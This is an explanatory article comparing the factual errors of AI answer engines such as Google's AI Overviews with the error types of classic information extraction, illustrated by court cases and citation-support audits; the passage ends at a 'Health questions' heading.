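# Errors of AI answer engines compared with the errors of classic information extraction

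## How answer engines and extraction systems work

An answer engine searches the web and has a language model write an answer from the pages it finds, usually with citations. The most familiar is Google's AI Overviews, the short summaries above its search results. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), they are now the first thing Google's 2.5 billion monthly users see when they search for information.

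Information extraction, which automatically turns text into structured facts such as database entries, is much older than answer engines, and researchers have recorded its errors since the early 1990s. Both kinds of system take text that people wrote for other people and produce statements of fact that may not match it. Their errors can look very similar. For example, both can attach a fact about one person to another, or give a source that doesn't contain the fact. How similar the errors are depends on how each system works internally.

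### Triples, slots and types

Extraction systems store a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). In most classic systems, the designers fix the list of relations in advance. In slot filling, for example, the system has to find the values of predefined attributes, or slots, of a named person or organisation in a large text collection. *Overview of the TAC2013 Knowledge Base Population Evaluation* (Surdeanu, 2013) lists 41 slots for that year's evaluation, 25 for persons (spouse, city of birth, criminal charges) and 16 for organisations (founders, subsidiaries, website). The list also specifies whether each slot takes a name, a value such as a date, or some other string of words. Some slots, such as city of birth, take only one answer, while others, such as spouse, can take several.

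A type constraint is a finer rule of the same sort that limits what kinds of things a relation can connect. For example, only a person can be a spouse, so if a triple gives a city as someone's spouse, a program can reject it without checking the source text.

### From text to database

Here is an invented passage about two people with the same surname:

> Anna Keller founded the Alder Clinic in 1998. Marta Keller has directed it since 2011, the year she married the architect Paul Ott in Vienna.

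A system that makes no mistakes extracts three triples from the text: (Anna Keller, founded, Alder Clinic), (Marta Keller, directs, Alder Clinic) and (Marta Keller, spouse, Paul Ott). The dates need extra fields. A classic pipeline extracts this information in seven steps, though their order varies between systems.

1. Find documents. The system searches its collection for text that might mention the person or organisation in question. In the 2013 evaluation the collection held about 2.1 million news stories, web pages and forum documents. If the search misses the page with the Keller passage, all three triples are lost. If it brings back pages about some other Alder Clinic, every later step works on the wrong material.
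2. Recognise names. A tagger marks the two Kellers and Paul Ott as persons, the Alder Clinic as an organisation and Vienna as a place. Suppose it mistakes Vienna for a person. The output may then include (Marta Keller, spouse, Vienna), and a type constraint won't catch it, because the constraint relies on the tagger's label.
3. Resolve coreference, that is, work out which expressions refer to the same thing. Here "it" is the clinic and "she" is Marta Keller. A system that ties "she" to the first woman in the passage produces (Anna Keller, spouse, Paul Ott). In Surdeanu's own example, a short text about Michelle Obama, the only sentence on the wedding is "She married him in 1992", so the system has to trace two pronouns back to their names.
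4. Link entities, which means deciding which real person, place or thing a name refers to, usually by matching it to an entry in an existing database. If the database has only one Keller at the Alder Clinic, both women may land in that entry, and a single Keller then founded the clinic, directs it and has a husband. Slot-filling organisers gave systems some help against this: each query came with a document that mentioned the right person or organisation, and with the position of the name in it.
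5. Classify relations. For each pair of entities a classifier picks a relation from the list, or none. After training on many founders who also ran their companies, it may read "has directed it" as (Marta Keller, founded, Alder Clinic). It may also pick the wrong name after "married" and output Vienna as the spouse. Here the type constraint does help, provided that the tagger got Vienna right.
6. Merge duplicates. Other pages will mention "Dr Keller" or "M. Keller", and the system has to decide which triples repeat one another. If it merges too readily, the two women become one again. If it merges too little, it reports the same marriage twice, and the 2013 scorers gave credit for only one of the two answers and counted the other against the system.
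7. Store each triple with its source. From 2013 slot-filling systems had to report the exact character positions of the names and at most two sentences of justification. A pointer to a page that mentions only Anna would leave a true triple about Marta with a source that does not back it.

Engineers can stop such a pipeline after any step and inspect the output, so they can trace an error to the step that caused it. This takes some care because errors can pass from one step to the next. For example, a wrong tag in the second step may not be noticed until a wrong relation appears in the fifth.

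### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks an answer engine whether the founder of the Alder Clinic is married, and one of the pages it can find contains the Keller passage. The right answer is that the passage does not establish whether the founder is married.

The engine may begin by rewriting the query. In its guide for website owners, Google uses the term "query fan-out" for a set of related queries that the model generates and runs at the same time. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". For the clinic question, one might be "Dr Keller Alder Clinic husband", which omits the first name, the only thing that distinguishes the two women.

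Retrieval and ranking come next. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, quotes the steps from Google's November 2026 document *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. For AI Overviews, Google's systems take the ranked results of the ordinary search, check whether they are relevant to the query, and pass snippets from them to the model. Fan-out searches can add more pages. A page about Marta Keller's wedding would match the words of a query about a husband and rank well, but it would still concern the wrong person.

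Choosing passages can also cut out context that an answer engine needs. A snippet that starts at "the year she married the architect Paul Ott" leaves out the name that "she" refers to, whereas an extraction system normally has access to the whole document when it resolves the pronoun.

Then the model writes the answer. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) explains that AI Overviews use a customised version of Gemini, Google's language model, which works alongside the ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of people, places and things. Given one snippet about Anna and the clinic and another about a nameless "she", the model could easily produce this fluent answer: "Yes. Anna Keller, who founded the Alder Clinic in 1998, married the architect Paul Ott in 2011." The model resolves who "she" was, and whether the two Kellers were one person, as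 it writes, without a separate component for either task. It leaves no label or database entry that an engineer could inspect afterwards. Google concedes that both AI Overviews and AI Mode, its more conversational search feature, may "misinterpret web content or miss context".

The finished answer includes citations. Google wrote in May 2024 that it had built AI Overviews to show only information that top web results back up, and its 2026 document calls the step that links the answer to supporting pages "corroboration". According to Google's *AI features and your website*, the models continue to identify supporting pages while they generate the response. A linked page therefore may not be the source of the model's wording. For example, an answer about Marta could link to a history of the clinic that mentions only Anna.

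In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 AI Overviews and found a median of eight links per overview. Of the domains cited, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. Fan-out would produce such a gap, but the researchers could observe the system only from outside.

An answer engine can keep records much like those of slot filling. According to the trade publication PPC Land, a grounded answer (one based on retrieved sources) comes with a record of the searches the system ran, the passages it used, and the part of the answer each source supports. An outside auditor usually has only the answer, the links and the linked pages.

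### Fixed relations and free prose

Extractors and answer engines differ structurally mainly in their output. An extractor outputs either a relation from a fixed list, whose two arguments have fixed types, or nothing. An answer engine writes free prose without having to specify a relation or types.

A model could produce the sentence "The Alder Clinic is the work of Anna Keller and the architect Paul Ott" by blending the founding, directing and marriage relations. No source contains any such relation between Ott and the clinic, and the sentence leaves unclear whether he designed the building, put up the money or did something else. An extractor would have had to output a specific relation, which an assessor could then have marked wrong. A type constraint would not help here either, since architects do work on clinics.

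Prose of this kind has to be turned into something more like triples before anyone can check it. Xu and colleagues had a language model split each AI Overview into atomic claims, which are single factual statements that can be checked alone, and replace pronouns with the full names they stood for. This resembles the first half of an extraction pipeline, but it runs on the answer instead of the source.

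The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Open information extraction takes its relation phrases from the text and needs no fixed list. A University of Washington team in the 2013 evaluation started with this method but had to write rules by hand to map the phrases onto the official slots. Answer engines, in turn, use structured data. *Google Shows How Structured Data Reaches AI Mode Answers* (Southern, 2026) reports on a Google slide about the machine-readable markup that website owners add to their pages. The markup first goes into Google's indexed entities, and AI Mode does not read the raw markup when a query comes in. Google has also described training AI Mode to fetch additional facts from the Knowledge Graph. Neither description suggests that the stored entries restrict which relations the model may put into a sentence.

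### Names for the errors

The Keller passage can supply an example of each main type of error.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity conflation | Treating two different entities as one, so that facts about one attach to the other | Anna Keller married Paul Ott. |
| Relation conflation | Replacing the relation a source states with a similar one, or merging two stated relations into one that no source states | Marta Keller founded the Alder Clinic. |
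| Type violation | An answer or triple that breaks a type constraint | Marta Keller's spouse is Vienna. |
| Source misattribution | Crediting a claim to a source that does not make it | "Marta Keller directs the clinic", with a link to a page that mentions only Anna |
| Unsupported claim | A claim that the cited sources do not back, whether or not it is true | The clinic has 40 beds. |
| Source divergence | Answering faithfully from a page on the right topic that reports different details from those asked about | Asked who directs the clinic now, the engine names the director from a page of 2005. |

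The terms overlap. Every source misattribution is also an unsupported claim, and an entity conflation often is too, because conflating entities is one way a system can produce an unsupported claim.

Studies label these errors differently, and many of the labels describe only the result. Xu and colleagues sort claims into five groups: clear, vague (the sources back the claim only in broader terms), ambiguous (the sources conflict), incorrect (a source contradicts the claim) and omitted (no cited source addresses it). One AI Overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while the cited pages described a loop around it without entering orbit. The researchers classed this as "incorrect"; it is also a relation conflation. Another overview listed Coachella tickets on AXS, a ticket site that none of its sources mentioned, and they classed this as "omitted". By the same rules, Anna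 Keller's supposed marriage would probably also count as omitted, since the passage does not say whether she married. That label would not show that the engine had mixed up two people.

What counts as one claim also varies. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a developer tool that treats each sentence as one claim and counts it as ungrounded if any part lacks support. A sentence that names Google's founders correctly but dates the founding to 1975 therefore counts as ungrounded. If the same sentence were split into atomic claims, only the date would count as an error, and the error rate would be lower.

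Even the distinction between two relations can change. The slot-filling organisers had separate slots for "employee of" and "member of" until 2013, when they merged them because they were so similar. After that, confusing the two no longer counted as an error.

### Precision, recall and F1

Extraction researchers score their systems with two fractions. Precision is the share of a system's outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of the facts it should have found that it did find. Suppose that a text contains ten facts and a system outputs eight triples, six of them correct. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. F1 combines the two:

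$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This system's F1 is about 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays near the lower of the two. A system that outputs only one triple, a correct one, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. Its F1 is 18%, while the ordinary average would be 55%. The University of Washington system had the highest precision of any 2013 submission, 63%, but its recall was 10%, so its F1 was also about 18%.

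Recall is harder to measure than precision because nobody can list every fact in two million documents. The 2013 assessors approximated such a list by pooling the answers from all the systems and from human annotators, then judging which were correct. The annotators themselves had a precision of 86% but a recall of only 57% when measured against that list.

Some auditors of answer engines use "recall" and "precision" in another sense. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Neither measures how much relevant information on the web the answer left out.

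Precision and recall still apply in their original sense to the tools that auditors use. To test their claim splitter, Xu and colleagues had two annotators check 1,379 claims it had extracted from 100 AI Overviews. The annotators found 24 faulty claims and 273 facts that the splitter had missed. Precision was therefore 98.3% (1,355 of 1,379 claims) and recall 83.2% (1,355 of 1,628 facts), for an F1 of 90.1%. Because the splitter missed about one fact in six, the researchers never compared those facts with sources.

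## Individual wrong answers traced to their cause

Tracing a wrong answer to its cause requires the query, the exact answer and the pages it was based on. Public reports seldom include all three. Most start from a screenshot, and by the time someone looks for the source, the engine may be giving a different answer. Court files tend to be more complete because the parties have to save their evidence. One of the best documented errors in an AI Overview comes from a lawsuit in Munich.

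### Two firms treated as one

Verlagshaus24 is a publishing house in Munich. On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for its name together with "Betrugsmasche", German for a scam. Google's autocomplete offers that word after the name. The AI Overview began "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". It then described subscription traps, debt collectors and a firm that kept changing its name to cover its tracks, and listed Medienverlag 24 and SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH among the aliases. A search six days later produced a different text, in which Verlagshaus24 was "also known as Medienverlag24" and people were billed for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many could not remember.

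The publisher and a subsidiary sued Google. In its judgment of 28 May, the regional court compared the two overviews with the pages they linked to (LG München I, 2026). No linked page connected the publishers with the other firm or reported that they switched names. The first source listed, a law firm's warning article, did not mention the publishers.

Extraction researchers call this entity conflation, and the fault is probably in entity linking or in the merging of duplicates. Verlagshaus24 and Medienverlag24 look alike ("Verlag" means publisher), and once a system treats them as one company, it applies every complaint about one to the other. The second overview also states the false merger outright with "also known as", a relation that slot filling covered with its alternate names slot. The source misattribution probably follows from the same mistake, since the law firm's article may well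 support claims about the company it warns of. A type constraint would not have helped, because both names belong to companies and any company can send a bill.

The mix-up may not explain the whole text, since some of the claims could have come from pages about the right company. According to the English translation of the judgment on PPC Land, Google's lawyers pointed to review sites and forums where customers complained about the publisher itself, for example about subscriptions they had paid for but not received, and about changes of name and web address. The court banned eight of the ten statements the publisher had listed, but it decided in interim proceedings, where plaintiffs only have to make their case credible. It also worked from only the text and the links, so the judgment does not establish whether Google's search systems or its language model first confused the two firms.

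Vetrugno calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but considers the court's theory of liability new (*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). The court held Google directly responsible because the overview contained new statements, which Google could have checked against the linked pages. A Google spokesperson said the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors" (Xpert.Digital, *When AI commits character assassination*, 2026), and the company planned to appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

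### One professor's conviction, another's name

A few months later a court in Aachen dealt with a similar error about a person. The applicant was a doctor who had been a chief physician and professor at a university hospital until June 2026. In August a colleague told him what a search for his name with the word "Freistellung" (release from one's duties) brought up. According to the lawyer Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, AI Mode gave a detailed answer about his release, a criminal conviction and several labour court cases. All of this had happened to another former university professor.

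The doctor complained to Google the same day, but Google replied that it would take no action. Searches with further terms brought up similar texts. On 24 September the court issued an interim injunction against three versions of the answer, as *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) also reports. The doctor had given a sworn statement, and the judges already knew that the criminal case had been against someone else.

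The label is again entity conflation, but the step that failed is harder to identify than in the Munich case, because Pfitzer does not name the pages AI Mode drew on or say whether the two professors had similar names. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026), which discusses two German rulings, describes entity conflation as "how true facts become a false answer about you". That fits the Aachen case well, because AI Mode attributed a real conviction and a real dismissal dispute to the wrong person.

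In both German cases, the query joined a name to an accusation. A search for a name and "scam" returns the closest matches even if no page connects the two, and a page about somebody else's scam may match quite well. The model then receives a question that partly presupposes the accusation, along with pages that confirm an accusation, perhaps against someone else. This mechanism is a guess, but it would explain why both Munich overviews opened with "Yes".

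The Aachen judges added that Google could easily have discovered that the statements were false by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. If so, the system could tell the two men apart when asked about the difference, but failed to do so when it wrote the original answer. However, one remark in a court order is weak evidence for this.

### Presidents with degrees from Wisconsin

In May 2024, soon after Google released AI Overviews to all its US users, people began sharing odd answers. One was a response to the query "Which US Presidents went to UW-Madison" (the University of Wisconsin–Madison). Henry Farrell recalls the answer in *Google AI fails the taste test* (Programmable Mutter, 2024) as thirteen presidents with 59 degrees between them.

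Proof News' *Lessons From Google's AI Mistakes* traced one of Google's wrong AI answers to a Wisconsin Alumni Association article. The article's subheading said it gave the graduation years of "alumni with presidential names". It listed 14 degrees earned by people named Andrew Johnson, in classes from 1947 to 2012, though President Andrew Johnson died in 1875.

Proof News classes this error as humour that the system treated as fact, and the article was indeed a joke. An extraction researcher would probably call it a failure of entity linking. Several graduates were named Andrew Johnson, and the system linked the name to its most famous bearer, the president, as entity linkers tend to do when they have little context. It also merged those graduates into one man with 14 degrees, though the article had already done the same. A check of dates would have rejected the result, but a type constraint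 would have accepted it, because a president is a person and people can earn degrees.

The subheading gives a reader enough to get this right, but the system may have passed the model only a snippet from further down the page. One observation points to this explanation. After the overview had disappeared, Proof News still got the same joke as a featured snippet, an older Google feature that shows a passage from a single page. So choosing that passage for that question was enough to cause the error, even without a language model writing the answer.

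### Relatives and relations without a source

A system can also distinguish two people correctly but invent a relationship between them. An AI Overview of 10 August 2025 described the footballer Joaquín Correa as the brother of Ángel Correa, another footballer. The two are unrelated, as Wikipedia's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* notes beside a screenshot of the answer.

A classic extractor can easily make this mistake when it classifies relations. An extractor trained on many sentences about siblings also learns that two people with the same surname in one sentence are often related. An extraction researcher would count (Joaquín Correa, sibling, Ángel Correa) as a false positive because the text gives no grounds for it. If the source page called the two men teammates, the error is also a relation conflation, because the system replaced one relation with another. If the page only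 listed their names, the claim is unsupported. The triple satisfies its type constraint in both cases, because the sibling relation only requires two persons.

A month earlier, the *Irish Times* columnist Fintan O'Toole had found that AI Overviews gave him a whole set of false relatives, including wives, and he wrote a column about them. Nugent's *Who Does Google AI Think You Are?* divides these relatives by origin. Some came from people with names similar to O'Toole's, which is entity conflation. Others were named in articles that also had information about him, and the system had apparently treated appearing in the same article as a family tie. The rest had no source at all. Nugent is summarizing O'Toole's column and gives neither queries nor counts, so his account is weaker evidence than the court files. Still, it suggests that a wrong answer about someone's family can have at least three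 different causes, which users can't tell apart from the answer alone.

According to Nugent, O'Toole also worried that the column would make matters worse. It put his name on the same page as those of his supposed wives, and a machine could misread the column's tone.

### The right page and the wrong fact

The clearest confusion of relations in the 2024 reports came from a search for "Cost of commuting SF bay area", which returned "$16 - $25 per hour" as the highlighted answer. Proof News found that the linked article was relevant, but that the figure was the hourly rate a gig worker in it earned while working downtown. The system presented a rate of pay as a commuting cost, which in slot filling would be a correctly extracted string assigned to the wrong slot.

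A more specific type constraint might have prevented this error. A constraint that accepts any amount of money lets the hourly wage through. Hardly anyone pays for a commute by the hour, so requiring an amount per trip, month or year would have excluded the wage.

When the reporter at Proof News repeated the search, the overview gave a different wrong answer. It put the average cost at $12,650.56 a year, or about $50 a day, and credited a Chamber of Commerce study. The study does contain these numbers, but they estimate the wages people hypothetically lose through time spent commuting, not what they spend on fares or petrol, so the answer combined relation conflation with source misattribution.

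Google's system was only partly to blame. The reporter found the study through an article in the *San Francisco Examiner*, and the press coverage, especially the headlines, was already unclear about what the study measured. If the overview took its wording from the newspapers, it may have repeated a vague source rather than misread a clear one. Confirming this would require seeing the pages the model was given.

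### A garbled command

Some errors garble only the wording of a fact. In May 2024 the linguist Mark Liberman asked Google "how to install R in linux on a chromebook", R being a programming language for statistics. In Language Log's *Google AI Overview has a ways to go* (2024), Liberman reports that the answer told users to install "R base" and "R base Dash Dev". The packages are called r-base and r-base-dev. When Liberman typed the line in, the installer could not locate any package called R, Dash or Dev.

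Readers disagreed about the form of the error. One pointed out that the overview had set two separate commands in a different typeface, joined by an "and" in ordinary type. Liberman replied that the overview was combining pieces of two wrong commands, and that neither reading worked in practice. Another possibility is that the system split a single correct command in two, since the installer accepts several package names in one command.

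Nobody identified the source page, so it is unclear which step failed. The spelled-out "Dash" looks like speech, so the text may come from a video transcript that was already garbled. The model may equally have introduced the error itself. In extraction terms this is a normalisation error, because the system found the right package but wrote its name in the wrong form. Checking the name against the list of existing packages would have caught the error, and the installer in effect did this when Liberman ran the command.

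### Faithful answers from false pages

Google published an explanation of the odd answers in May 2024. It wrote that AI Overviews generally did not "hallucinate" and that their errors usually came from misinterpreting the query, missing a nuance of language on the web, or not having much good information to work with.

Its main example was the query "How many rocks should I eat?" Almost nobody had asked this before the screenshots spread, and hardly any pages treated it seriously. Google calls such a gap a "data void". One of the few pages on the subject was a satirical piece that a maker of geological software had republished on its website, and the overview linked to it. Farrell, who ran the search while it still worked, traced the piece back to *The Onion*. He thought the critics who spoke of hallucinations were wrong, because in every example he had looked at, the model had repeated a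 false claim from the web.

Users who searched Google for "cheese not sticking to pizza" read in an AI overview that they should add non-toxic glue to the sauce. The advice seems to come from a 2013 Reddit comment with much the same wording, including the word "tackiness". Google blamed sarcastic forum posts in general. Proof News suggested that the comment had reached the model through its training data. If so, Google may not have retrieved it from a web page to write the overview.

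Google's explanation fits these cases well but others poorly. Google acknowledged that AI Overviews had misread the language on web pages "in a small number of cases", and the commuter's hourly wage is a clear example. Google also said that AI Overviews show only information backed up by top results. That is harder to reconcile with the Munich overviews, which made some claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

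The difference between misreading a page and repeating a false one matters most for the remedy, and a case from 2026 is a clear example of the second error. The FBI alleges that an Oregon man posed on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn as an injured receiver for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, and with an accomplice took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. When some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up, search engines and AI systems "occasionally stated" that he was a real player, according to a court document quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The document attributes this to his false posts. It does not allege that he wrote them to influence AI Overviews, although the word "poisoned" in the headline might suggest this.

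An extraction researcher would find no error in this answer, because the man's own posts presented him as a 49ers receiver and (the man, plays for, San Francisco 49ers) is a correct triple from them. Slot-filling assessors would also have marked it as right, since they judged an answer by the text that came with it. Better coreference or entity linking would not have prevented the mistake, nor would a type constraint, since he is a person and the 49ers are a team. To avoid it, the system needed either a reason to distrust the man's account of his own career or a way to check that account against the team's roster.

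The man then put the false answer back on the web by sharing a screenshot of it in a post about his "NFL Journey", since deleted. The screenshot showed an AI Overview that described him as a wide receiver for the team, so anyone who checked the claim could find a page on which Google appeared to confirm it.

### Fakes, vanished answers and frequency

Screenshots are easy to forge. In its 2024 post, Google complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots", some of which showed dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking during pregnancy and depression. Google wrote that those overviews had never appeared. It had an interest in saying so, but Proof News also mentions an apparently faked screenshot that led to a correction in *The New York Times*, and it tested the examples it received for that reason.

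Google advised anyone who came across such a screenshot to run the search themselves. Repeating the search can confirm a genuine answer while it still appears, but a different result doesn't prove the screenshot is fake, because answers change. The commuting answer had changed within days. The Munich overview changed between 20 and 26 January, and a search on 10 February, after the publisher's lawyers had written to Google, produced another text with similar accusations. Later overviews included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. Google told the court that the disputed text no longer appeared after a revision through machine learning. Pfitzer advises people who find false answers about themselves to save a screenshot with the search terms, date and time, because the next query may produce a different answer.

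After the 2024 episode, Google announced more than a dozen technical improvements to AI Overviews, including limiting satire, relying less on forum posts that could mislead, and not showing overviews for some kinds of query. The rocks and glue answers are therefore poor evidence of what AI Overviews do now. The German cases of entity conflation are better evidence because they date from 2026.

A single verified case proves that an error can happen and, if the source is available, sometimes shows how, but it doesn't show how often. People share funny answers and sue over harmful ones, while a slightly wrong commuting cost usually goes unnoticed. Proof News worked from about two dozen responses and did not claim that they were typical. Google's figures from the same month don't give an error rate either. Google said that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, but gave no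 number for either. It also reported a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with an overview, but that figure counts harmful or obscene material, not factual errors such as naming the wrong person as a man's brother. Measuring an error rate requires choosing the queries before seeing the answers and then checking every answer.

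## Audits that check answers against the pages they cite

Several groups have measured error rates in this way since 2025. Xu and colleagues collected the trending searches in 19 categories from Google Trends in the US every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026. They entered the searches into Google using an automated browser with no history that could influence the results. Of the 55,393 queries, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an AI Overview. The rate was 64.7% for questions and 9.5% for other queries. About half of the queries were about sport.

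The researchers saved each overview and downloaded the pages it linked to. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into 98,020 atomic claims, about 13 per overview, and compared each claim with the full text of all the linked pages. A claim passed if any of those pages supported it, so the audit does not measure whether each link appears next to a claim that its page supports.

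### Five labels for 98,020 claims

The model gave every claim one of five labels. The examples come from the paper.

| Label | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 82,933 | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. A linked page reports the same. |
| Vague | 4,271 | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars should end at about 10:30 p.m. One linked page gives that time, but for the 2025 ceremony. |
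| Ambiguous | 1,367 | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024. One linked page has 2024, another 2023. |
| Incorrect | 2,609 | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon. The linked pages describe a loop around it without entering orbit. |
| Omitted | 6,840 | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026. No linked page mentions AXS. |

Xu and colleagues count the last three groups, 11.0% of all claims, as unsupported. Most of these claims were missing from the linked pages, which happened about 2.6 times as often as a claim contradicting one of the pages.

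The labels only partly match the error types of information extraction. The Artemis claim confuses two relations, orbiting the Moon and looping around it, and a type constraint would miss this error because a spacecraft can do either. The *Good Grief* claim may not be a mistake by the engine, since its sources gave different years and it had to pick one.

The Oscars claim is more worrying, although it counts as supported. It presumably passed because another linked page gave the ceremony's usual length, which would let a reader estimate when the 2026 show would end. But if the engine copied the time from the page about 2025, it made an entity conflation error, treating two ceremonies as one, and the audit scored that error as a success.

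The checking model's instructions also require it to mark a claim as incorrect if the overview swaps a page's values for X and Y, even though both numbers appear on the page. The researchers did not count these swaps separately, so the 2.7% includes an unknown number of conflations. There are probably more among the omitted claims.

Two annotators re-checked 100 of the model's verdicts, twenty for each label, and agreed with 98 of them. In the other two the model had been too generous, and it never failed a claim that a page supported. Weighted by how common each label is, its accuracy was 95.6%. This is a good result, but the sample is thin where it matters most. Twenty "clear" verdicts stand for almost 83,000 claims, and one of the twenty was wrong. If one in twenty of all the "clear" claims actually had no support, the unsupported share would rise by about four percentage points. (The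 faulty verdict may only have been "clear" where "vague" was right, in which case the total would not change.)

### Pages the checker could not read

The 11% is too high partly because the researchers' program skipped Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, YouTube and similar sites, which often require a login and block automated visitors. These sites supplied 14.2% of all links, and a claim that came from one of them would usually fail the check. Of the 9,449 claims labelled incorrect or omitted, 5,658 were in overviews with at least one such link. If the unread pages supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

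That figure is probably too low, even as a floor. Some of the 5,658 claims contradict a page that the model read. If a YouTube video supported such a claim, the sources would conflict, and the claim would become "ambiguous" under the study's rules, which still counts as unsupported. Reclassifying only the omitted claims as supported gives a floor of about 6.7%.

The other problem is pages that change by the hour. In the Climate category only 48.2% of claims passed, because most of its queries were about the weather. Xu and colleagues think that Google took the temperatures and wind speeds from its own weather feeds, and that they were right at the time. When the program read the linked forecast pages hours or days later, the numbers had changed. Overviews about school closures had the same problem. Changing pages affect the total much less than social media does, since Climate supplied only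 128 overviews. After the researchers removed such queries from three other categories, between 85.9% and 94.8% of claims were supported in every category except Climate.

So 11% is best read as an upper limit, and the true rate is perhaps between 7% and 11%, provided the model did not wrongly pass many claims.

### The Oumi analysis

In April 2026 *The New York Times* published a test of AI Overviews that it had commissioned from Oumi, an AI start-up. The Star reprinted the article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. Since the set includes the answers, Oumi could check whether an overview was right as well as whether its links supported it.

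In October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, 85% of the AI Overviews gave the right answer. In February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3, 91% did. Over the same period, according to the article, the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the company's own account, bases the second pair of figures, 37% and 56%, on the only 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both rounds. These are shares of all the overviews for those questions, right or wrong. As shares of the correct answers, they are about 42% and 60%. A rise of that size on 158 questions is unlikely to be chance, but the questions may not be typical, because they were the ones for which Oumi had usable overviews and links in both rounds.

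The level in February is better established than the rise. Oumi assessed 1,609 overviews from that round, and 1,472 gave the right answer. Of the correct ones, 842 (57%) contained at least one unsupported claim. The other 630, or 39% of all those assessed, were both correct and fully supported.

Oumi's test of support was strict. Many of Google's links point to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi kept only the overviews in which every link pointed to a passage that its program could find. Its checking model, HallOumi++, was given only those passages, so a fact two paragraphs further down the page would count as unsupported. Webb concedes that nobody outside Google knows how much of a page Gemini receives. Staff checked the model's judgements by hand on a sample of 25 accurate overviews and found an error rate of about 3%.

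Some wrong answers cited a good source. When asked for the date Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's website, which lists Ma among its members, but answered that there was no record of his induction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes another case, in which the question was which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google cited a relevant tourism website but misread it and answered with the Neuse River instead of the Little River. In extraction terms, the engine filled the slot with the wrong river from a suitable page. A type constraint would not have caught the error, because both answers are rivers.

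In another case, the sources were poor. Google said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, but it opened in 1986. Of the three pages Google linked to, a Facebook post gave no date, a travel blog was inexact, and a Wikipedia article gave both years. Xu and colleagues would probably have labelled this claim "ambiguous", whereas Oumi, which had the right answer, could mark it as wrong.

### Google's objections

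Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said that the study had "serious holes". He argued that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. According to Webb, Google prefers a version of the set with checked answers and about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about three percentage points of each other.

Errors in the answer key can distort the 91% figure, but they don't affect the check of claims against linked pages, which doesn't use the key. The objection about unusual questions is stronger. The Decoder notes that OpenAI picked questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, which makes the set harder than everyday searches. It also notes that Oumi did not test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results.

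This objection applies even more to a calculation in the *Times* article, which starts from Google's five trillion searches a year and arrives at tens of millions of wrong answers from AI Overviews an hour. Nine per cent of all searches would be about 50 million an hour, but that assumes an overview on every search and an error rate as high as on SimpleQA. The error rate for ordinary queries is unknown. If overviews appeared as rarely as they did in Xu and colleagues' study, a 9 per cent error rate would give about 7 million wrong answers an hour.

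### Counting claims and counting answers

The two studies seem to disagree badly: 11% unsupported in one, 56% in the other. Much of the gap disappears once both count the same thing. The 11% is a share of claims, while the 56% is a share of answers with at least one unsupported claim, and a long answer has many chances to contain one. If each claim fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one failure is

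$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.11$ and $n = 13$, this comes to 78%. Xu and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim in 58% of the 7,491 overviews they could check; the other 3,141 had support for every claim. The observed share is lower because unsupported claims cluster in some overviews, which leaves fewer of them in the rest. In 205 overviews, more than half of the claims were unsupported.

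Oumi's comparable figure is between 52% and 61%, depending on how many of the wrong answers also contained an unsupported claim. The two studies therefore agree quite closely when whole answers are compared, and one of them used queries that people were typing into Google. This weakens Google's complaint about unrepresentative searches, at least on the question of whether the cited pages support the answers.

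Oumi found no support for 33% of the claims it checked, three times the rate Xu and colleagues found. Its overviews had only about three claims each, so the share of flawed answers was similar in both studies. Several differences in method could explain Oumi's higher rate. Its checker read passages, while the one Xu and colleagues used read whole pages. It also judged sentence by sentence, so a sentence with three facts failed if one of them lacked support. Oumi's questions were also harder, and the two studies used different grading models. Separating these effects would require running both checkers on the same overviews.

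### Health questions

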